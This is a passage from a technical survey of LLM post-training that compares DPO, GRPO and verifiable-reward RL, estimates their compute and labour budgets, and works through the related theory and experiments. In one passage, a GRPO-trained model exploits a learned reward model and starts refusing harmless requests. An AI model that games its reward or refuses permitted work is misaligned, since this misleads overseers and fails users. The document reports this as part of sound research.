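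NVIDIA's later report partially tests Lambert's hypothesis. He guessed in the conversation that Nemotron 3 Ultra would not use DPO, and the recipe has no DPO stage. But his explanation was that NVIDIA had moved to SFT data closer to the model's own outputs, and much of the data came from DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. This is the same situation in which he thinks DPO helped Olmo 3. His hypothesis could still be right if RLVR and two rounds of distillation remove the rough edges instead, since these stages all train on the model's own rollouts.

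A drop in the extra work needed for reinforcement learning could also explain the timing. DPO was originally attractive because it avoided that work. A developer that has built a system for large-scale RLVR has already done most of it, and can add a reward model or grader as another source of reward. This matches Timbers's observation that after R1, leading developers moved preferences into the reward of the reinforcement learning stage. On this account, they could have stopped using DPO even if they still found preferences just as useful.

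The size of an organization also affects its choice of methods. Lambert recalls that the Allen Institute fitted reasoning into its existing three-stage recipe for Olmo 3 because rebuilding the process around reinforcement learning would have strained a small team. This suggests that the institute kept DPO, and other developers dropped it, partly for convenience. To separate convenience from technical merit, a developer would have to run the same modern recipe with and without a DPO stage.

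### What developers do not publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish far less about how they train their leading models. In a November talk at Cornell University, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) lists the latest GPT models among those that use MOPD. The slide doesn't specify the training stages, the number of specialists or the rewards, so it is consistent with learning from a DPO-trained specialist or only from specialists trained with verifiers.

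Google has published more about its open models. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distillation from a larger model, followed by reinforcement learning. The rewards came from reward models trained on human feedback, from running code, and from checking answers to mathematics problems. Google thus used preferences and verifiers in the same stage, and the report does not mention DPO. Google may not use the same methods for its flagship Gemini models, which are much larger and have different uses.

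Most of the detailed reports come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Moonshot and Zhipu, or from smaller developers such as the Allen Institute and South Korea's Motif and Upstage. Two large American companies, NVIDIA and Microsoft, also publish them, but their models are not the strongest available. Published recipes can still produce models close to the frontier on some tasks. In Xiaomi's own tests, MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 71.9 on DeepSWE against 74.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The gap was much wider on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit security flaws, at 47.9 against 70.0. Nobody outside the closed laboratories can check how similar their recipes are to those in the table.

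Open reports can also leave things out. When Timbers suggested that the largest laboratories no longer need some kinds of preference training, Lambert replied, "Or they don't tell us." A developer has more reason to describe a new method than a short DPO stage that is already well understood.

A list of stages also omits what a model learned from other models. Timbers suspects that Chinese developers distill from the leading closed models as well as from their own specialists. NVIDIA says it used other developers' models. For its chat data, it sampled several responses from GLM-5 and had a reward model choose the best one, so preferences influenced the data before reinforcement learning began. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation from other companies' models. Its *MAI Thinking 1* model card describes SFT on model-generated responses and reinforcement learning on verifiable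 reasoning, software engineering and tool use.

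## How much compute and paid work goes to each kind of training?

Most published figures on training compute cover broad categories, such as "post-training" or "reinforcement learning", and do not separate verifiable rewards from preferences. They suggest that the leading developers used little of their compute for post-training in early 2024 and now use more than half of it. The figures are a poor measure of the role of preferences, because DPO has always needed little compute and reinforcement learning often includes rewards based on preferences.

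### Estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI

The largest shift appears in a chart by SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm. Lambert showed it in his Cornell talk in November 2026. The chart divides the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI by workload. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%, while the share for pretraining, the initial training to predict text, falls from 67% to 7%. The share for everything else, including serving customers, rises from 28% to 38%.

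The later quarters are estimates, and the last one was only half over when Lambert spoke. He took the chart from a news site, OfficeChai, and does not explain on his slide how SemiAnalysis got the numbers or where it counted experiments. Counting them differently could change the numbers a lot. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

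Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing shows that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The article estimates that at least 66% of this went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. That is close to the SemiAnalysis chart, in which pretraining and post-training together make up 62% at the end of 2026. But the filing's figures do not separate pretraining from post-training, so they do not show whether one replaced the other.

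Epoch AI estimates that research and training took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and running models for users took the other half. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also run the two developers' models for their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether that compute belongs in the total. Including it would lower every training share.

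### What other developers spend

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts all of V3's post-training at 5,000 GPU-hours out of 2.788 million, or 0.2%. At the report's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that cost about $10,000. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of its pretraining cost. If its pretraining took about as many GPU-hours as V3's, post-training took at least 266,000, over 50 times as many as for V3. This probably exaggerates the change, because V3 learned some of its reasoning from R1-series models, and the 5,000 hours do not seem to include training those models.

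Other developers were slower to make this change. SemiAnalysis analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimated in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that Alibaba's Qwen team was spending about 5% as much compute on post-training as on pretraining. They thought Google had spent less than 5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch. They give no method for either number.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the SemiAnalysis chart, where post-training ends up almost eight times as large as pretraining. DeepSeek compares post-training with the cost of pretraining, while the chart shows the training two companies ran each quarter. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. A company that reuses a base model can have a low pretraining share for many quarters, even if pretraining accounts for much of what each model cost to develop.

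### Where the compute for reinforcement learning goes

Reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to generate rollouts. In its largest job, Microsoft AI used 4,096 of 4,864 chips (84%) for generation and the other 768 to update the model. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes only a third as many arithmetic operations as training on it. But a model generates one token at a time, so the chips spend much of their time moving data to and from memory. Microsoft AI also generates many rollouts that it never trains on. It first generates 16 rollouts per task and drops tasks whose pass rate is too high or too low. It then generates another 128 for each remaining task and checks the pass rate again.

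The length of a rollout depends heavily on the task. Lambert's talk includes a Microsoft chart of a million rollouts from one day of a production run:

| Task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive coding | 34 minutes | 1 |
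| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

If a developer ran equal numbers of instruction-following and software engineering rollouts at these durations, software engineering would take up 98% of the time. Its share of the compute would probably be somewhat lower, because a software rollout includes time spent waiting for tools, and in tasks with many turns Microsoft's servers can reuse earlier computations for 97–98% of the text they process. According to Republic World's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI*, Microsoft's training software can support runs of several weeks or months on thousands of GPUs.

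Some of the compute goes to work other than generation and updates. Lambert lists graders and the monitoring of models' reasoning. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that this monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored.

DPO avoids nearly all of this computation because it generates nothing during training. Suppose each response in a pair has 1,000 tokens and the model has $N$ active parameters. Reading or generating a token takes about $2N$ operations, and training on it takes about $6N$. The policy trains on 2,000 tokens and the reference policy reads them once, for a total of $16{,}000N$. A GRPO step on one prompt with 16 rollouts of 10,000 tokens generates and trains on 160,000 tokens, which takes $1{,}280{,}000N$, or 80 times as much. Someone must first produce the two responses for DPO, but a developer can reuse them in every later run. The factor of 80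 comes entirely from the number and length of the responses and doesn't measure how much the model learns from them.

### Paid work

People also do much of the work behind training, as labelers, programmers and domain experts. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, estimated that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning in February 2026, compared with "probably less than a quarter even six months ago."

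The estimate is a remark by one executive, Rane, who heads Scale's products for agents and reinforcement learning environments. He did not specify whether he was counting projects, hours or revenue. "Involves" is also loose enough that it could include a project to label preferences for a reward model. Scale is no longer a good sample of the industry either. Kourabi and Patel report that several AI developers mostly stopped hiring it after Meta absorbed much of the company, to keep Meta from learning what data they wanted.

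Kourabi and Patel's description of the market supports the direction of Rane's estimate, though not its size. They count more than 35 startups that sell environments, which are simulated settings where a model can attempt tasks. A copy of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Doctors, lawyers and finance professionals design tasks, write expected solutions and specify how to reward the model. Some write strict verifiers and others write rubrics for graders, so money spent on their work can pay for either kind of reward.

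Spending on labor can also be out of proportion to the amount of training. OpenAI can reuse a website copy for later models. If it ran 100,000 rollouts on one copy, the purchase price would be 20 cents per rollout. Other tasks need hardly any paid work. Microsoft built more than 150 environments and 130,000 tool-use tasks with a system that needs only a plain English description of each environment. But for its reward model, it used only judgments by human annotators, hired through several vendors. A developer could therefore spend more on preference labels than on verifiable tasks and still generate most of its rollouts on the verifiable tasks.

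### Reinforcement learning also includes preferences

None of these figures shows the share of verifiable rewards. The 55% in the SemiAnalysis chart covers all post-training, so it would include supervised fine-tuning, distillation and even a DPO stage. DeepSeek's 10% is just as broad. V3.2 had a single reinforcement learning stage, which used rule-based rewards for reasoning and agentic tasks and a grader with rubrics for general ones. (Lambert and Timbers's survey does not list this grader.)

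Microsoft gives durations by type of task, which does not correspond neatly to type of reward. For example, a rollout in the instruction-following category may get one score from a program that counts words, another from an AI judge and a third from the reward model.

A reward model can itself use a lot of compute. Microsoft's is fine-tuned from the same base model as the policy. It scores a group of responses by processing the whole group once per response, in a different order each time, because only the score for the first response in the list is reliable enough to use. For eight responses of 1,000 tokens each, it processes about 64,000 tokens. By the same rule of thumb, this takes $128{,}000N$ operations, twice as many as generating the eight responses and training on them. Including the policy's reasoning, which can be much longer than its final response, would reduce this ratio. Still,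 a substantial part of the compute for such prompts can go to predicting human preferences, and all of it counts as reinforcement learning.

### A smaller share of a larger total

A falling share does not have to mean a falling amount. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers, in which a developer expands only its reinforcement learning and keeps the other stages exactly as they were:

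| Stage | GPU-hours before | GPU-hours after |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| DPO | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 30,000 | 480,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Share of DPO | 10% | 1% |

DPO's share falls tenfold even though the developer trains on the same pairs for the same number of steps. If the developer had doubled the DPO stage to 10,000 hours, DPO's share would still have fallen to about 2%.

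Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's spending on serving customers rose from $1.02 billion to $2.38 billion, even though its share of the compute bill fell from about 44% to 27%. Pretraining compute may also have grown while its share fell. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute grew by that factor over the period of the SemiAnalysis chart, pretraining compute would have grown about 1.8-fold despite its share falling from 67% to 7%, and post-training compute would have grown nearly 190-fold.

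The amount of compute used for a kind of training does sometimes shrink. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, and most leading recipes have dropped DPO entirely. Over the same period, developers may well have increased the compute they use on preferences through reward models and graders, but the categories in these figures are too broad to show it.

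### Does more compute mean more influence?

A budget mainly reflects where a developer expects additional compute to help. If 5,000 GPU-hours of preference training are enough to give a model a good tone, using 50,000 would be wasteful, however much users value the tone. A large budget is still some evidence that a method matters. If Kourabi and Patel are right that OpenAI kept the same base model for 18 months, its progress during that time came mainly from post-training, and the company had good reason to put more compute there.

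Microsoft's data for merging its three specialists show how far apart two measures of the same training can be:

| Type of data | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| STEM and coding | 56% | 89% |
| Agentic tasks | 11% | 9% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

STEM and coding samples were on average roughly 25 times as long as helpfulness and safety samples. Compute depends mostly on the number of tokens, so helpfulness and safety used very little of it. Microsoft found that it was important to balance the mixture by number of samples, and that the small share of tokens did not harm the model's helpfulness or safety in practice.

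Microsoft calls its final round of reinforcement learning "lightweight", but the model slowly got worse at reasoning on complex tasks unless the round also included some STEM and coding data and allowed long responses. A small final stage could therefore damage abilities that took far more compute to train.

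## Which results carry over to verifiable rewards?

The formula for the optimal policy holds for a verifier's reward just as it does for a learned one, and the ideas about coverage also apply to RLVR. DPO and GRPO also have closely related gradients. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't carry over, because a verifier's judgments are not random. Many current recipes break the conditions of the results that do carry over, for example by dropping the KL penalty or clipping the updates.

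### The optimal policy with a 0-or-1 reward

Nothing in the derivation of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ depends on where the reward comes from. With a verifier's reward of 1 or 0, the formula multiplies the reference probability of every right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, keeps the wrong ones as they were, and rescales. If the reference policy is right with probability $p$, the optimal policy is right with probability

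$$p^* = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

Nobody can compute the denominator, $Z(x)$, for a learned reward, but for a verifiable reward it depends only on $p$, which a developer can estimate from a few dozen rollouts.

Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly 10% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.5. Then $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 7.39, the odds of a right answer go from 1:9 to 7.39:9, and the success rate rises to about 45%. Other starting points give:

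| Starting success rate | Optimum with $\beta = 0.5$ | Optimum with $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One in a million | 0.0007% | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 96% |
| 1% | 7% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 45% | 99.96% |
| 50% | 88% | 99.995% |

If the reference policy's success rate is zero, the optimal policy's is also zero for every $\beta$, because the formula multiplies the reference rate. The formula also preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers. If the reference policy writes a clear, correct solution three times as often as a clumsy but correct one, so does the optimal policy.

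Some developers replace the reference policy during training, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps for R1-Zero. If each stage reached its optimum, it would multiply the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, a success rate of 10% would rise to 45% after one stage, 86% after two and 98% after three. Three stages would have the same effect as one stage with a third of the penalty.

The formula describes the optimum but does not show whether training can reach it. With $\beta = 0.1$, a success rate of one in a million on a question should rise to 2.2%, but the model would need about a million rollouts on that question to produce its first right answer.

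### How GRPO changes the optimum

GRPO doesn't maximize the plain reward, because it divides the advantages by their standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out the effect on the optimal policy. If the previous policy has a success rate of $p_{n-1}$, the advantages of right and wrong answers differ by $1/\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}$. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the success rate of the next policy satisfies

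$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}\right).$$

This is the earlier formula with $\beta$ multiplied by the standard deviation, which is never more than 0.5. GRPO's effective penalty is therefore at most half of $\beta$. In the example with a starting rate of 10% and $\beta = 0.5$, one iteration raises the success rate to 99% instead of 45%.

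The success rate does not always rise at every iteration. With a heavy penalty of $\beta = 2$, it goes from 10% to 37%, falls to 24%, and settles near 26%. It overshoots at first because the standard deviation is small when most answers are wrong, which makes the advantages large. Mroueh proved that if the rate settles, it settles above its starting value, provided that the starting value is neither 0 nor 1. For some combinations of $\beta$ and starting rate, the success rate never settles.

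He tested the analysis on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with $\beta = 0.1$. One pass through the training questions raised average accuracy on 1,319 test questions from 21% to 37.5%. Questions with a starting success rate of zero barely improved, as the theory predicts. However, he estimated each rate from 50 samples, so a question that the model gets right 1% of the time has a 61% chance of being measured as zero.

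The theory predicts a much larger gain than the model achieved. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of a correct answer should grow by a factor of at least $e^{20}$, or about 500 million, which would bring nearly every question with a nonzero starting success rate close to 100%. Mroueh attributes the gap to computational and statistical errors. The theorem also treats each question separately and lets the policy be any distribution, while the model had to generalize from training to test questions. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect but not its size. The analysis leaves out clipping, which Mroueh considers technically hard to include.

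### Training without a KL penalty

Many recipes, including DAPO and ScaleRL, set $\beta$ to zero, which makes the formula for $\pi^*$ divide by zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then depends only on the expected reward, not on the starting model. Every policy that is always right therefore scores equally well, including one that gives the same solution each time.

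As $\beta$ goes to zero, however, $\pi^*$ approaches the policy obtained by removing all wrong answers from the reference policy and scaling up the probabilities of the right ones to sum to 1. This policy has the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy of any policy that is always right. The divergence is $\log(1/p)$, or about 2.3 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time.

*RL's Razor* (2025) gives a reason to expect something similar from training without a penalty. With a 0-or-1 reward and under certain regularity conditions, policy gradient training converges to the optimal policy closest in KL divergence to the starting point, among those the model can represent. At each step, the model samples responses that are already likely and training shifts probability toward the right ones, which tends to move the model no further than necessary. A developer could then drop the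 penalty and still get roughly the policy that the theory describes for a very small $\beta$.

Actual runs can end at a policy other than the optimal one closest to the reference, because they stop before convergence and usually clip their updates. That closest policy would have kept the reference's mix of correct answers, but DAPO reports that responses to the same question became nearly identical under plain GRPO.

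### From GRPO's gradient to DPO's

The two methods are also related in how they update the model. Suppose GRPO samples only two rollouts for a prompt, a right one $y^+$ and a wrong one $y^-$. The rewards are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Without clipping, the KL penalty or the division by response length, the update follows

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big).$$

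DPO on the same pair, with $y^+$ as the preferred response, follows

$$\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^-) - \hat r_\theta(x,y^+)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big).$$

The DPO and GRPO updates have the same direction, and both make the right response more likely and the wrong one less likely. They differ only in the factor that scales them, which is always one half for GRPO. When DPO training starts, every pair has a weight of one half, so the DPO update is $\beta$ times the GRPO update.

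The two methods then slow down for different reasons. DPO gives a pair less weight as the model learns to rank it correctly. GRPO keeps the same weight but has fewer pairs to learn from, because two fresh rollouts have different rewards with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. That probability falls from 50% at a success rate of 50% to about 2% at a success rate of 99%.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) extends the comparison to groups of any size. In a group of $K$ rollouts with $m$ right and $n$ wrong, the unclipped GRPO gradient is

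$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\big(\bar s^{+} - \bar s^{-}\big),$$

where $\bar s^{+}$ and $\bar s^{-}$ are the averages of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the right and wrong rollouts. This equals the average difference over all $mn$ pairs, times a positive factor. With two right rollouts out of eight, there are 12 pairs and the factor is 0.43.

The paper concludes that GRPO and DPO are equivalent up to positive weighting. This is a weaker claim than it may seem, because different weights can change the direction of an update over many pairs, even though a positive weight on a single pair changes only the update's size. DPO's weights depend on how well the model already ranks each pair. The pairwise form is also not specific to GRPO. For any policy, the gradient of the success rate equals $p(1-p)$ times the average difference in log-probability gradient between right and wrong responses, so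 every method that follows this gradient compares right responses with wrong ones.

Clipping has no effect on the first update on a batch. If a developer makes only one update per batch, as *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) assumes in its analysis, the pairwise formula is exact for the reward part of the update. With more updates, the objective still compares all right and wrong rollouts in a group, as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows, but with clipped ratios. If a token in the right rollout has reached its clipping limit while the tokens in the wrong one have not, training keeps lowering the probability of the wrong rollout but no longer raises the probability of that token.

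Shen and colleagues put DPO outside the family of methods that includes GRPO. In their view, GRPO maximizes the expected reward of the policy's own responses, and DPO replaces this objective with one derived from preference data. This is compatible with the result about gradients, because the two methods do nearly the same thing with a given pair but DPO in its original form never produces new pairs.

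### Are two rollouts enough?

If GRPO works by comparing right and wrong rollouts, it might not need large groups. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *It Takes Two* by training with groups of two instead of 16. They argue that a group is useful mainly because it supplies pairs to compare, whereas the usual view is that a group must be large to estimate the average reward accurately.

The argument uses a standard way of reducing noise, subtracting a quantity with similar errors. The same model writes both rollouts for the same prompt, so the two gradients should share much of their noise, and subtracting one from the other cancels the shared part. The benefit depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the gradients. If both are equally noisy, the difference has $2(1-\rho)$ times the variance of one gradient alone. A correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance by 60%, but one below 0.5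 increases it.

A pair of rollouts gives only a rough estimate of the success rate $p$, since the estimate must be 0, 0.5 or 1, but Wu and colleagues showed that the errors average out over many pairs. A correct rollout gets an advantage of +1 if its partner is wrong and 0 otherwise, so its average advantage is $1-p$. For a wrong rollout, the average is $-p$. These averages equal the advantages in a large group without division by the standard deviation, a step that Dr. GRPO omits.

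The experiments used models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained on two sets of mathematics problems and tested on five benchmarks. Groups of two went through the same questions as the larger groups, so they needed 150,000 rollouts instead of 1.2 million. Training with groups of two took 21% as long and reached 98.1% of the larger groups' average performance. The smaller groups were also faster in similar comparisons on code and on geometry questions with images.

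The average does not show a small but fairly consistent loss. Groups of 16 gave higher mean accuracy in 19 of the 25 comparisons, including all 15 with the 1.5-billion-parameter models. The largest difference in mean accuracy was 4.85 points, for the 7-billion-parameter model on a set of American competition problems. One of the smaller models also solved only 46.8% of the 2025 AIME problems at least once in 32 attempts, against 56.4% with groups of 16.

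Hard questions are the most obvious weakness of small groups. At a success rate of 10%, 81% of pairs contain two wrong answers, and the model learns nothing from them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends groups of two for success rates between 30% and 70%, and larger groups for hard problems. Wu and colleagues answer that eight pairs, sampled at different times, are at least as likely to contain a right answer as one group of 16, and more likely if the model has improved in between. But this holds only when the number of rollouts is equal, and in their main experiment groups of two had an eighth as many attempts at each question. They also tried replacing pairs in which both answers received the same reward, as DAPO does, and in a longer run this version outperformed groups of 16 in less time.

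Later work supports the comparison of pairs but not the choice of two as the group size. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with groups of two, four and eight answers. At every group size, each update moved the parameters along only about two directions. Training was still faster with larger groups because they gave a more accurate estimate of the direction from wrong to right answers.

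*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO's gradient is a U-statistic, an estimate that, like the sample variance, averages a function over all pairs in a sample. This gives a formula for the gradient's error, which determines the optimal group size. For a fixed number of rollouts, larger groups mean fewer prompts. According to *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026), an intermediate group size is best, and its value depends on how much of the noise comes from the prompts and how much from the rollouts.

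### Fresh data matters more than the loss

If DPO and GRPO use similar gradients, the source of the data should matter more than the choice of loss. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) tested this on both verifiable and non-verifiable tasks. DPO on freshly generated pairs performed about as well as GRPO, and both did far better than DPO on a fixed dataset. A semi-online version of DPO, which only occasionally updates the model that generates the responses, came close to the fully online methods.

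The result is good evidence that DPO's loss can work with a verifier. But most theorems about DPO assume that people labeled a fixed dataset before training began, so their sample sizes and coverage terms describe the version that did worst. Labels from a verifier also cost almost nothing, so a bound on how many labels training needs is less useful than it is when people supply them.

### One framework for both kinds of feedback

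*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) derives losses for preferences and for verifiable rewards from the same principle. In preference training, the preferred responses come from one distribution, $\mathcal{D}^+$, and the rejected ones from another, $\mathcal{D}^-$. Many preference losses can be understood as estimates of how much the two distributions differ.

The measure of difference is an $f$-divergence, the average of $f(\mathcal{D}^+/\mathcal{D}^-)$ over responses from $\mathcal{D}^-$, where $f$ is a convex function. Choosing $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the KL divergence, and $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives a version of the $\chi^2$ divergence. The corresponding loss is

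$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}\big[g(\hat r_\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}\big[f^*(g(\hat r_\theta))\big],$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ is DPO's implicit reward, $g$ is an increasing function, and $f^*$ is a function computed from $f$, called its convex conjugate. The lowest possible value of this loss is minus the divergence. Minimizing it raises the implicit reward of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones.

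A verifier's rewards can define distributions of preferred and rejected responses, even though the verifier doesn't supply such responses itself. Haldar and colleagues assign responses with above-average rewards to one distribution and those with below-average rewards to the other. When rewards are 0 or 1, these are the right and wrong answers. Their method, f-GRPO, samples fresh groups of responses as GRPO does, but uses DPO's implicit reward in its loss.

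f-GRPO provably improves on the reference policy's average reward and, for suitable choices of $f$ and $g$, raises the average at every iteration until it reaches the maximum. Ordinary GRPO without clipping also achieves a higher average reward than the reference policy, but always leaves some probability on below-average responses. The proofs assume infinitely large groups and an exact optimum at each iteration. They also require a reference policy, so they do not cover training recipes without one.

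In experiments on mathematics, f-GRPO's gains over GRPO were modest. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best version raised accuracy by 1.1 points on a set of 500 problems and by 1.9 points on the 2024 AIME. Across six versions and six combinations of model and training data, f-GRPO had a better average rank than GRPO in 30 of 36 cases. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, so the advantage may not hold at the scale of current frontier models.

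The framework also lets a developer combine both kinds of feedback in one loss. Haldar and colleagues tested this on safety training, using a learned reward model because no verifier was available. The model trained with GRPO exploited the reward model and began to refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how recycling reduces a person's carbon footprint. Giving half the weight to a fixed set of preference pairs prevented this. But reinforcement learning added little in this experiment, since the best mixed version scored 66.3 on their combined measure of safety and usefulness, and the best version trained on preference pairs alone scored 66.1.

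### What happens to Bradley–Terry when labels are certain?

A developer can also turn a verifier's results into preference pairs by labeling the right answer as preferred and the wrong one as rejected. But the Bradley–Terry model assumes noisy judgments, and a verifier always ranks the response with the higher reward first. The verifier's mistakes don't add this noise, because it usually makes the same mistake each time it checks the same response.

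When a verifier's labels are certain, they have the same effect on DPO as unanimous human labels. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) shows that the gap between DPO's implicit rewards then grows without limit for every value of $\beta$. If the verifier is right, a developer may want the wrong answers to disappear, but DPO no longer has the same optimum as the KL-penalized objective. For a question with a starting success rate of 10% and $\beta = 0.5$, the objective's optimum is a 45% success rate, while DPO keeps pushing the rate toward 100%.

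To get 45% from DPO, the developer would have to reverse a random 27% of the verifier's labels, because Bradley–Terry predicts that a response with a score of 1 beats one with a score of 0 in 73% of comparisons.

The lack of a finite optimum also leaves the mix of right answers undetermined. The verifier gives every right answer the same score, so the data contain no pairs that rank one right answer above another. Any policy that never gives a wrong answer fits the labels perfectly, whether it writes many solutions or only one. The KL penalty would normally determine the mix, but it is too weak to do so when the labels are deterministic.

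IPO handles labels that are certain better, because its target gap between implicit rewards is finite. Reaching the target multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/(2\beta)}$, as does the optimum of the KL-penalized objective with twice the penalty. If the pairs connect all the answers, every right answer must also have the same implicit reward, so the right answers keep their original relative proportions. With $\beta = 0.25$, IPO's optimum gives a 45% chance of a right answer to the same question. Dropping the Bradley–Terry model of human preferences makes the theory fit verifiers better.

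*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) keeps DPO's implicit reward but fits it to rankings based on several verifiers. The paper notes that the implicit reward changes as the policy trains. The policy is always optimal for its current implicit reward, but this does not mean that training maximizes any fixed reward from the verifiers.

### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

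Training on verifier-labeled pairs worked in practice before the term RLVR existed. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) started from Llama 2 70B Chat and about 7,500 GSM8K problems. In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, a program compared the final answers with the stored ones, and the researchers formed 10 pairs of right and wrong solutions per problem. If none of the model's solutions was right, they used one written by a person. This gets around the rule that zero probability stays zero, since the right solution doesn't have to come from the model.

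They added a term to the DPO loss that rewards the model for making the right solution more likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}.$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the correct solution, and $\alpha$, set to 1, weights the extra term. Each round used the previous round's model as the reference policy.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
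| Starting model | 55.6% |
| Plain DPO on the pairs from round 1 | 61.8% |
| SFT on the right solutions from round 1 | 65.2% |
| DPO with the extra term, round 1 | 73.1% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% |

The extra term accounts for 11 points in the first round. Without it, the right solutions became less likely during training, which is the likelihood displacement that preference theory describes. Training only to imitate the right solutions made the wrong ones more likely too.

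Fresh pairs also helped more than a larger single round. Two rounds of the usual size reached 78.0%, while one round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%. The gains shrank quickly, and the fourth round added only half a point. Pang and colleagues suspected that reusing the same problems limited further improvement. Accuracy on a harder set of competition problems also rose, from 12.5% to 20.8%.

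### The coverage principle

Preference theory measures how well the data covers good responses by comparing a good policy's probabilities with the reference policy's. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to pretraining and study what a pretrained model needs for best-of-$N$ sampling, in which the model writes $N$ responses and a verifier picks a correct one if there is one. The success rate is called pass@$N$.

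Their measure is the coverage profile of a model $\hat\pi$ for a good policy $\pi$:

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \mathbb{P}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

The coverage profile is the share of the good policy's responses that are at least $N$ times less likely under the model than under the good policy, so lower is better. Global coverage depends on the largest ratio of the good policy's probability to the model's, while the coverage profile only measures how often that ratio is too large for the number of samples available.

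Chen and colleagues proved that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ to succeed. With a number of samples proportional to $N$, the shortfall from the good policy is about as large as $\text{Cov}_N$. The usual measure of a pretrained model, its cross-entropy loss on text, can miss this. Suppose each question has one good response, and two models give it the following probabilities:

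| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good response, on 90% of questions | 10% | 3.2% |
| Good response, on the other 10% | One in a million | 3.2% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| Success with best of 10 | 59% | 27% |
| Success with best of 1,000 | 90% | Nearly 100% |

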